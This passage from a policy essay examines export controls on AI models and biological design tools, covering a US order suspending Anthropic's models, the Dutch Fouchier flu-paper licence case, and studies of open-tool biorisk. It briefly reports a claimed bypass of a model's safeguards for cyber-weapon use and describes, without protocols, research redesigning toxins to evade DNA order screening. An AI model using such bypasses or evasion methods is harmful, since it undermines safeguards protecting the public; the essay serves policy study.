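- **Section 4817 of Title 50** is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It belongs to the same process that produced the control on synthesizer software.

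David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

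### Is access to a model an export?

The central question in the legal dispute was what Anthropic had exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model as possible exports.

The weights fit the regulations best, because a person who has them can run a copy. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

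Some of the models' answers could also be exports, if they contain information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without identifying any particular answers or controlled items in the letter.

The theory that giving users access is an export is the most doubtful of these. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. A Fable user sends questions and gets answers but doesn't see the weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

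The likely counterargument is that access begins to resemble a transfer if someone can copy enough of a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code. BIS still expressly excludes object code from the deemed export rule. The comparison supports Anthropic's side but does not settle the matter, because BIS has written no similar exclusion for access to AI models.

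In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. As Rozenshtein argues, the bill also suggests that existing rules did not already cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. In November 2026 BIS issued new controls on some remote access to computing power, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That rule concerns advanced chips and foreign data centres, so it does not settle whether export controls apply when a foreigner remotely asks a model for a protein design.

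No court has answered the question either. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

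Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 began to return the next day. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was at first available only to American organisations. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. The government has therefore shown that it can stop access to a model quickly, but it has not shown that the law allows it to do so.

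### What the order means for open weights

The order does not give Commerce an obvious way to control a model that is already public. Published software is not subject to the EAR, so an export licence requirement would not apply to it. A letter would also achieve little in practice, because the maker of an open model cannot switch off other people's copies. Anthropic could switch its models off because it ran them on servers it controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also notes that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

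Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might itself have used the published exemption, on the ground that its software was widely disseminated. That reading seems generous, because the exemption requires the software itself to be publicly available. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but none could download its weights.

The case is harder when a letter arrives before an open release. If a company plans to post a proprietary design tool next month, the tool is still subject to the EAR, and BIS could try to require a licence for any transfer to a foreign person. The company could reply that the tool will be exempt once it is public. BIS could answer that making it public would itself involve an unlicensed export. The Anthropic order did not test this argument, because Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights.

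A university laboratory would be in a stronger position, because a tool that came out of fundamental research and that the laboratory always intended to publish was never subject to the EAR. But a laboratory that received such a letter might well agree to hold the tool back, and that decision could bring the tool under the EAR.

An order like this one would be a greater risk to developers whose biological tools remain closed than to those who had already posted their weights. BIS can send an "is informed" letter about an unlisted item, so it would not need to wait for the Australia Group to agree on a listing. A letter could go to a company that offers a protein generator through a server, or to a laboratory that limits downloads to vetted users.

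The White House has since left open models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI as well, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". That wording does not address what the government might do before release.

### Catch-all controls and help from US persons

Under section 744.4 of the EAR, exporters need a licence for any item subject to the regulations, listed or not, if they know that someone will use it to develop, produce, stockpile or use biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot ignore clear warning signs. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that BIS also emphasised catch-all controls of this kind when it issued new guidance on advanced AI chips.

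If the developer of a gated design tool knows that a user is working on weapons, section 744.4 requires it to refuse access or seek a licence, even if the tool is EAR99. The rule has little effect on an open release, because a published tool is not subject to the EAR.

Section 744.6, by contrast, controls what people do. It applies to "US persons", a group that includes American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Without a licence, they may not knowingly support the development or production of biological weapons anywhere. Support includes performing a service that they know may assist such work, even if no item subject to the EAR is involved.

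A researcher who posts a general protein generator publicly, with no particular user in mind, does not know of any weapons programme and so does not support one in this sense. If the researcher later learned that a user worked for such a programme and then helped that user adapt the tool, the help could be unlawful, even though the tool would still be public and exempt.

BIS can also inform a US person that a specific activity needs a licence because it could support a weapons programme. If BIS sent such a notice to a laboratory about to post a specialised virus model, it would not need to settle whether the model is subject to the EAR. But it would have to treat publication to the whole world as support for a weapons programme, which would be hard to justify without evidence that a particular programme meant to use the model.

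## Have other governments required a licence to publish?

In the spring of 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send a paper on a modified flu virus to the American journal *Science*. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first such demand in Europe. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence three days later and published the paper. A court upheld the demand in 2013, but a higher court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right.

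The case is the closest precedent in biology for requiring a licence to release a design tool. Fouchier relied on the exemptions for public-domain information and basic research, and the court that ruled in 2013 rejected both. A developer in Europe would probably rely on the same exemptions.

### How a flu paper became an export

Fouchier worked at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where the US National Institutes of Health was funding research into whether H5N1, a bird flu virus that does not spread easily between people, could evolve to do so. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that the team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. A team under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, had done similar work and submitted it to *Nature*.

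American officials reacted first, sending both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication once the safety and security questions had been reviewed. In late March the board read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. The vote on Fouchier's paper was twelve to six.

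The Dutch government wanted to make its own assessment, but it had no law specifically on dangerous research findings. Officials saw an export licence as the only legal tool they had, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), a presentation by a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. The European Union's control list covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing or producing them.

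Dutch ministers told the lower house of parliament in a letter of 7 March that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). They had already issued one, on strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the work at the February meeting. No experts on security or non-proliferation had attended, and the ministers wanted someone to assess the security and proliferation risks before the findings were published.

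Two days later a Dutch newspaper reported that Henk Bleker, the state secretary who decided on licences, thought refusing one could prevent publication. CIDRAP News covered the story in English in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

Fouchier at first refused to apply. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, in remarks reprinted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He planned to send the paper to *Science* anyway, reasoning that the First Amendment would protect the journal once it had the text. A ministry spokeswoman pointed out that exporting without a licence was a crime. Enemark reports that the maximum penalty for a deliberate or severely negligent breach was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

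On 19 April ministers repeated the demand in a letter to the Tweede Kamer. They wrote that the manuscript contained detailed information about making a listed pathogen, so Fouchier needed a licence before submitting it. The same applied to a companion paper he had written with Kawaoka and a British researcher. The ministers denied press reports that they had already decided whether to grant a licence.

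Thirty experts met in private at the foreign ministry in The Hague on 23 April. They included the researchers, representatives of both journals and officials from Indonesia and Vietnam, which had supplied virus material for the studies. Bleker later told the Tweede Kamer that the meeting was meant to help the government form a view, not to reach conclusions or make recommendations.

Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, according to *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, a study of the case by the export control researcher Charatsis. On 27 April, in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) told parliament that he had granted it. The short letter mentions only two considerations, the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. A ministry statement quoted by Enemark adds freedom of research,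 health and safety, but neither document explains how Bleker weighed them. *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June.

The Dutch government insisted on making its own decision, but then gave much weight to an American panel. The United States did not use export controls on either paper, and Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature* about a month before Fouchier's. Although the two studies were similar, only Fouchier's, from Rotterdam, needed a licence.

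### Why the district court rejected both exemptions

Erasmus Medical Center objected to the licence requirement even though it had the licence. The government dismissed the objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the District Court of Noord-Holland in Haarlem, which ruled for the government on 20 September 2013.

According to Charatsis, both sides accepted that the virus was on the control list and that technology relating to it was also controlled. They disagreed about the exemptions. The court held that it should read these narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also relied on Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep effective export controls.

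Fouchier's side argued that the paper contained nothing secret because the team had only used public information systematically. Scientists had published the techniques for modifying flu viruses years before, and earlier research had identified the relevant mutations. The court answered that the researchers' steps and choices had produced new results, so the paper went beyond what was already in the public domain. It also took the journal's willingness to publish as evidence of novelty.

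The regulation uses the Australia Group's definition of basic scientific research, which excludes work "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier's side described the project as an attempt to understand how flu viruses become transmissible through the air. The government replied that even if the overall aim was fundamental, the individual experiments had practical objectives. The court agreed, calling an airborne H5N1 virus a practical goal. It added that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic, since letting them do so would weaken the state's ability to meet its obligations under Resolution 1540.

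The court's reasoning about the public domain was sound. The exemption covers information that has already been made available, and Fouchier's results had not been. His argument would have exempted almost any discovery made with known methods, which would include most discoveries in biology. The point about the journal adds little, since journal editors expect every paper they accept to contain something new.

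The reasoning on basic research is weaker. Nearly every experiment has a practical goal, in that someone is trying to make something happen in a laboratory. But the definition depends on what the research is *primarily* directed towards, and a scientist may make a virus airborne in ferrets mainly to learn which changes allow it. If the immediate aim of each experiment determines whether it is basic research, the exemption protects little beyond theory and observation.

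Fouchier had not helped this argument, because he had publicly described the study as both basic research and a contribution to surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. Van der Bruggen called these descriptions "not so coherent" in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. But researchers are under pressure to make both claims because funders want to hear about practical benefits. Van der Bruggen also doubted whether purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences.

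Charatsis finds a deeper fault in the exemption's wording, which resembles the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, a guide for collecting statistics on research spending. Definitions written for that purpose give a licensing officer little help with a single manuscript. The manual includes a category of "oriented" basic research, which seeks general knowledge in the expectation that it will help to solve practical problems. The H5N1 work fits that description rather well, but the export rules do not mention the category.

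### What the critics answered

Many virologists objected to the whole idea of licensing papers. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP News (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that export licences were meant for tangible things that appear clearly on a list. He was wrong about the law, since the European rules had expressly covered intangible transfers for years. But scientists did understand the rules that way, and their surprise explains some of the anger. Van der Bruggen recalled that the Royal Netherlands Academy's president reacted very sharply at first, and that the Academy's members later regretted the tone.

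The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year with information about pathogens on the list. It warned the president of the European Commission that screening them could delay findings that public health workers need quickly. Fouchier expected hundreds of papers a year across the Union to need licences. The district court accepted that a licence requirement could delay research or restrict access to it, but gave more weight to preventing proliferation.

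These estimates probably overstate the burden, because the regulation controls information necessary for developing or producing a listed pathogen, and a paper can discuss a pathogen at length without containing such information. Someone would still have to decide which papers contain it, and the court's remark about researchers not judging their own work suggests that the authorities would decide in doubtful cases.

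Fouchier also criticised the list for including some pathogens and leaving out others "without sensible reasoning in light of biological weapon threats". The list did not include the H7N9 strain, which had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43 of them, and he did not expect the ruling to affect his plans to study the strain.

At the hearing, Fouchier's side argued that no other member state would demand a licence for a similar paper, so requiring one would put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage. The court dismissed this as hypothetical. The claim may have been hard to prove, but the system creates this risk because the EU writes the control list and the exemptions, and each country's own officials apply them.

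### The annulment and what it left open

The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015. The best-supported date is 18 June, which Enemark gives, but other sources give different dates. Arms Control Law gives 15 July, which is when the Dutch judiciary posted the decision online, according to a note in Charatsis. The main text of Charatsis gives 18 July, presumably a slip for 18 June, since it is three days after the posting. Van der Bruggen's slides give 22 June without explanation.

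The appeal court held that the government should never have considered Fouchier's objection and that the district court should never have taken the case. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one without conditions, so he had suffered no damage beyond his legal costs, and a ruling could not improve his position. The court did not accept possible future cases as a sufficient reason to hear this one. It did not discuss flu, weapons or the meaning of basic research.

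Neither side won on the main issue. The 2013 reasoning no longer has legal force, but it is still the only detailed judicial treatment of how the exemptions apply to an unpublished biology paper. The Dutch government carried on as before and told the Tweede Kamer that the ruling left its export control system intact. Van der Bruggen's slides from August 2015, however, describe a "continuing lack of clarity about the legal basis" for licensing publications. Both can be true, because officials may apply a rule that no court has confirmed.

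The decision also makes the requirement hard to challenge. Van der Bruggen explained that a researcher could go to court after being refused a licence or before applying for one. But few scientists would want to hold back a paper for years while the courts decided, and anyone who published without a licence would risk prosecution. As long as officials grant the licences they are asked for, the requirement may never come before a court again.

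Neither court said whether publishing in a journal inside the Union requires a licence. Van der Bruggen thought that formally it should not, but noted that an online article can reach readers worldwide within minutes. The Union's definition of export includes making technology available online to people abroad, which suggests that a licence is required. Conference talks raise similar problems. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public while the licence was pending, but he had already announced the main result in Malta.

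The episode did lead the government to ask the Royal Netherlands Academy (KNAW) for advice. The academy's report, *Improving biosecurity* (2013), proposed a small permanent advisory board that scientists could consult about the risks of their work. According to van der Bruggen, the government declined, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices are part of the government and so are not independent.

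### The European Union's present rules

The European Union replaced the regulation in Fouchier's case with Regulation 2021/821, but kept the exemptions he had relied on. They appear in general notes at the start of Annex I, the control list. The note on technology exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The note on software exempts public-domain software but not basic research. The definitions of "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" are the same as in 2012.

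The regulation's preamble says that universities face particular difficulties with export controls, partly because of their commitment to the free exchange of ideas, and encourages governments to give them guidance. Because the regulation does not exempt universities, a Dutch official could make the same demand today, and a court could reach the same conclusion as the Haarlem court.

American law treats posting a file as publication, but the Dutch authorities took the stricter view that the exemption must already apply when the file is exported. Under the Dutch view, a European laboratory could need a licence for the first upload of a listed tool.

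Article 9 of the regulation also lets a member state require a licence for an item outside the common list for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. A government worried about a particular kind of design tool could use this power without waiting for the Australia Group or the Commission. The general notes belong to Annex I, so a national measure would probably have to state its own exemptions, and could omit the public-domain exemption. Laboratories in other member states could still post the same kind of tool unless their own governments also required a licence.

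### The United Kingdom

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, Great Britain kept the 2009 regulation in its domestic law. The Haarlem court interpreted the same regulation, but Dutch rulings do not bind British judges. Official British guidance for universities is close to the Dutch position on unpublished work. It is less clear that officials would require a licence to post a file directly on a public website, and no British case like Fouchier's is widely known.

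British law also has a safeguard that was missing from the Dutch dispute. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 protects communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research and making information generally available to the public. Ministers may make an export control order that restricts these activities only if the restriction is necessary, and only as far as necessary.

Section 8 limits ministers' powers but does not give researchers an absolute right to publish. It applies to orders under the Act, so its effect on controls inherited from European law is less certain. But a British government that wanted a new rule against posting certain design tools would probably have to explain why a narrower measure would not be enough. Section 8 starts from the freedoms, whereas the court in the Dutch case started from the aims of non-proliferation and read the freedoms as exceptions.

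### Australia's rule on publication

Australia is unusual in having a law that deals directly with publication. Walker-Munro (2024), in *A missed opportunity*, explains that the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 regulates the intangible supply of technology on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, the brokering of listed items, and the publication of listed technology. Researchers in Australia therefore don't have to guess whether posting something online counts as an export.

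The list has two parts, one for military items and one for dual-use items. The Act requires approval to publish technology from the military part, but not from the dual-use part, which contains the items agreed in the Australia Group. The defence minister can, however, prohibit a particular publication by notice if it would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations.

If Fouchier had worked in Melbourne, he could therefore have published without asking permission, unless the minister had stepped in. The same would apply to a laboratory posting a listed dual-use design tool. But the laboratory could need a permit to send the tool privately to a colleague overseas, because that would be a supply. Australian law therefore favours open release over vetting, as American law does, but it at least lets the government stop a dangerous release.

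That power depends on the minister finding out in time. The Dutch government had six months between the Malta conference and its first public demand for a licence, and an American board was already examining the paper. A laboratory can upload a model without giving any such warning.

Parliament amended the Act in 2024, mainly to bring Australian controls closer to American ones for AUKUS, the defence agreement with the United States and the United Kingdom. The new offences cover supplying listed technology to certain foreign people inside Australia, passing on listed goods or technology that had earlier left Australia, and providing services connected with military items. Exceptions cover the two AUKUS partners, some other countries, and fundamental research. The first offence resembles the American rule on deemed exports. None of the three offences concerns open publication, where the older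 division between military and dual-use technology still applies.

Australia's Department of Defence had proposed a broader power, similar to the American "is informed" letter, during a 2018 review of the Act. The department could have notified someone that a technology was significant for defence or could be used to harm national security. That person would then have had to apply for a permit even if the technology was not on the list. Walker-Munro reports that industry and universities objected to the lack of scrutiny and transparency and to the likely damage to international collaboration, and the reviewer recommended other changes.

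Walker-Munro argues that the 2024 reform missed an opportunity to protect Australian research, in part because lists cannot keep up with new technologies. The 2018 proposal would have dealt with that problem for design tools, but it would have left developers unsure which tools might need a permit.

### China

In July 2026, journalists reported that the Chinese government was considering controls on open-weight models. Chinese companies publish many of the most widely used ones, so controls would affect researchers in many countries.

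China may not need a new statute to control model weights. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and technical data as well as goods, and it applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled items to a foreign one. The government could try to add weights to a control list, but like other governments, it would have to decide whether a free public download counts as providing something to a foreigner. A rule for large general-purpose models might also miss biological design tools, which are usually much smaller.

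### From a paper to a downloadable tool

The Dutch case helps least in deciding whether a tool is controlled at all. Fouchier's paper described how to make a particular listed virus, and his own side agreed that the list covered that kind of technology. A general protein generator, however, is not specific to any listed pathogen. The Haarlem court's view that exemptions should be narrow does not imply that list entries should be broad. Where a breach can lead to prison, there is a good argument for reading the entries no more widely than their words allow.

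A model fine-tuned on one listed virus is closer to Fouchier's paper, but officials would find it harder to judge whether the model contained information necessary for making the virus. An expert can read a manuscript in an afternoon and see what it contains, but to find out what information a model can produce, someone has to run it many times and then work out which of its answers are correct.

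Once a tool counts as controlled, its developer would probably have a weaker case for an exemption than Fouchier did. Most developers train on public data with published methods, and might argue that the result contains nothing new. The Haarlem court rejected nearly the same argument about flu research because the researchers' own choices had led to new results. Freshly trained weights are new in the same sense. Enemark similarly argues that publishing a paper gathers scattered information into a form that is easier to use. A trained model does this on a far larger scale.

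A developer would also find it harder to claim that the work was basic research. People build tools to use them, and a court that saw a practical goal in an experiment would surely see one in a program that designs proteins on request. If officials classed the tool as software, the developer could not make this argument at all.

Applying for the licence would also work differently. Charatsis asks who the exporter and the end-user of a publication are, since the author, editor and reviewers may all pass the text on and anyone may read it. The Dutch authorities found a workable answer by treating Fouchier as the exporter, because an author can withdraw a paper until it is published. They treated the American journal as the destination and publication as the stated end use. Officials could do something similar when a European laboratory uploads weights to an American hosting site, treating the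 site as the recipient and public release as the end use.

But a journal takes weeks or months to review a paper, which gives the authorities time to intervene, whereas a hosting site may make a file public within minutes. If the developer put the tool on a server in Rotterdam, no foreign company would receive it first, and officials would have to rely on the less familiar idea that making a file available to people abroad is itself an export.

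Unlike a paper, a tool also changes after release. Fouchier needed a single decision on a finished text, but developers publish new versions of their models, and users retrain them for purposes the developer never considered. Each new set of weights could be a separate item with different abilities, and an official who approved the first version would know little about the fifth. A licensing office might handle 100 flu papers a year by reading them, but it would need laboratory expertise and a good deal of computing power to assess 100 models, each with several versions.

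Enemark proposes a permit for targeted export, which would let a scientist send findings to a list of named recipients when both censorship and full publication seem wrong. Enemark argues that European law offered the Dutch government only those two extremes. But the government seems to have had other options, because the licence for the February 2012 meeting had already allowed a small group to see the details on strict conditions. Ministers also listed full publication to a limited group as an option in the letter of 7 March.

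For design tools, such a permit would amount to managed access with government approval. It might suit software better than papers, because a developer who keeps the weights on a server can cut off anyone who misuses the tool, while nobody can take back a paper that a scientist has already received. Enemark would also send the findings to every government in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse the exporting country of hiding weapons research. Doing the same for a model would mean giving the weights to 189 governments or finding another way to satisfy them about what the tool can do.

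## How much danger do openly released tools add?

Openly released design tools probably increase the risk of a biological attack slightly today. Most of the increase comes from a few specialised tools used by people who already know how to work with viruses or toxins. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. But the risk is growing, partly because AI agents can now run design tools for people who could not run them alone.

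### The argument for control

The argument for controlling open releases has four premises:

1. Some design tools would materially help a person or government that is making a biological weapon.
2. Nobody can recall a tool after its open release.
3. Safeguards do not bind a user who holds the weights.
4. Voluntary restraint is uneven, so some developers will release dangerous tools unless a law stops them.

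If all of these premises are true, a government that wants to keep a dangerous tool from weapons makers has to act before the release and cannot leave the decision to the developer. A licence requirement would let it act in time. The premises don't show that a licence would work, since a weapons maker might soon find a similar tool elsewhere, and they don't cover the drawbacks of a licence. But the argument requires only that *some* tools are dangerous, so evidence that most are harmless is a reason to keep a control narrow, not a refutation.

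### Recall, safeguards and restraint

The premise that released tools cannot be recalled is the least controversial. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, describes the spread of open tools as rapid and irreversible. Other developers also build new models from the ones they download, and these would still exist if the original were withdrawn. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, covers 1,196 models. Developers had made 253 of them by fine-tuning an existing model, including 58 from versions of a single protein language model, ESM-2.

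The premise about safeguards is also mostly right. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, but a user with the weights can remove a filter or retrain the model. The makers of Evo 2, an open genome language model, left some data out of its training, and researchers have already restored some of the missing ability. The restored ability was modest, so leaving data out may still slow down a user who lacks the skill to undo it.

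The use of safeguards is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites a finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. That figure probably comes from an earlier Epoch AI data set. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described the data set as covering more than 360 models, of which "fewer than 3%" had safeguards such as data filtering or access controls.

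Epoch AI's newer survey covers models released since September 2024 and gives a similar result. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, or 1.4% excluding the leading chatbots. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5% of the models.

These percentages make the lack of safeguards look worse than it is, because many biological models have no obvious use in a weapon. A model that predicts how the body absorbs a drug, for example, may not need a safeguard. Epoch AI also counted only safeguards that papers documented. It used a language model to extract most of the information, and its staff checked every safeguard that the model reported. The survey may therefore have missed some safeguards, but it is unlikely to have included any that don't exist. It did not test whether the safeguards work.

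The survey also found that developers had released the weights of only about 23% of the models, while 58% had public code for running them. According to Villalobos and Atanasov, some of the most capable tools, such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, come with more protection. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Nothing obliges other developers to take similar precautions.

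### Which tools cause concern

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. It is the most systematic attempt so far to find the tools that matter. According to Zakaria, the analysts collected 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 in the review cited earlier. They sorted the tools into eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' traits, and chose 57 leading ones for detailed assessment.

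RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools, mainly on their abilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available they were. It also mapped the tools onto the steps of developing a weapon, then combined the ratings into a single score for each tool. It rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case assessment. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity.

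The often-quoted figure that 61.5% of the riskiest tools are fully open refers to eight tools out of 13. A control aimed at those eight would be much narrower than one aimed at the whole field. There may be more such tools among the thousand or so that the analysts did not examine in detail. The list also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools they did examine had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

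The 61.5% figure is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Because availability counts towards the score, an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same abilities. A better test is whether developers restrict access more tightly for more dangerous tools, and the analysts found no correlation between dangerous abilities and accessibility. This finding supports the premise about uneven restraint more directly than the 3% figure does, although with only 57 tools the analysts could have missed a weak relationship.

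The index is more useful for setting priorities than for measuring danger. Zakaria presents it as a way to choose tools for deeper testing, and RAND describes existing assessments as mostly "static and descriptive". Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index also keeps the names of the 57 tools private. Secrecy makes sense for a list of tools that might help a weapons maker, but it prevents outside scientists from checking the scores.

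Specialised DNA models also did better than general-purpose ones in a November 2025 comparison, cited in the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They were better at predicting how active genes would be and at finding the mutations that change this activity. Fine-tuning may close the gap. For now, a model's size or fame is a poor guide to how much it could help someone alter a particular pathogen.

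### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, protein design tools could help a weapons maker produce new toxins, make known agents more potent, or create variants that diagnostic tests fail to recognise. The best-known experiment dealt with the related problem of whether a redesigned protein could get past the checks on DNA orders.

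Most screening software compares a DNA order with known dangerous sequences, so it might miss a protein with a similar shape but a different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with open-source design software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening programs flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the variants.

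The team then worked discreetly with other organisations for ten months to fix the problem before publishing, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The patched programs still missed about 3% of the variants.

The researchers and the journal *Science* also restricted access to some of the data and software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate need to see the material. This resembles the permit for named recipients that Enemark proposed after the Dutch flu case, except that a private body makes the decision instead of a licensing office.

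The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it did not show that any of the variants would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory work would be an important check but hard to do, because treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues got around this difficulty by redesigning harmless proteins and testing the new versions in the laboratory. The tools could produce variants with predicted shapes similar to the originals, but the variants did not necessarily keep the originals' activity. The researchers concluded that current tools cannot reliably rewrite a protein so that it both works and evades screening. They also found that testing the designs took a lot of time, skill and money.

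The word "reliably" matters because a weapons maker would need only one variant that works. But finding it would mean making and testing many candidates, and a group with the laboratory and skills to do that is already more dangerous than most.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, later tested the patched software on redesigned sequences that had been cut into fragments. Two of the four screening programs detected even short fragments well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Wittmann and colleagues still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they call for new methods.

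These studies give limited support to the idea that design tools help weapons makers. The software offered a possible way around one check, the screening of orders by sellers, but no one showed that it produced a deadlier toxin. A buyer would gain nothing by redesigning the protein if the seller does not screen orders at all.

Few people seem to be attempting misuse. James Diggans, one of the study's authors, works at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier. He told WBHM that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He put the number of people really attempting misuse at "very close to zero". The company's record can't include orders its software missed, and one success could cause a disaster. But the record is a reason to doubt that many would-be attackers are only waiting for better software.

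### Viruses written by a genome model

The strongest demonstration of what open tools can create is a set of working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write the viruses' complete genomes. The work first appeared in 2025 as a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

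The team generated thousands of candidate genomes and selected nearly 300. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they built 285 of these, and 16 (about 6%) produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some of the new viruses outcompeted phiX174, the natural virus the team had used as a template. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174, so the method might help to treat infections.

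Designing a genome is a bigger achievement than designing one protein, because the whole genome has to work together, but it is still a long way from designing a human pathogen. PhiX174 is small and thoroughly studied, and it infects a common laboratory bacterium, so testing hundreds of designs and discarding the failures is fairly cheap. A weapons maker would have no comparable way to test whether a virus spreads between people, and Fouchier's team had to rely on ferrets.

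The new viruses also partly resembled natural ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work in which the only viable phage genomes Evo 2 produced were close evolutionary relatives of known ones. This limit is less reassuring about small changes to a virus that is already dangerous. The review also stresses that a new sequence is not necessarily harmful. A dangerous virus would probably need several traits at once, such as the ability to grow efficiently in its host, spread and evade immunity.

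In a commentary in the same journal, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University said the work raised biosecurity concerns. They called for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, instead of relying on voluntary safeguards.

### What a design still needs

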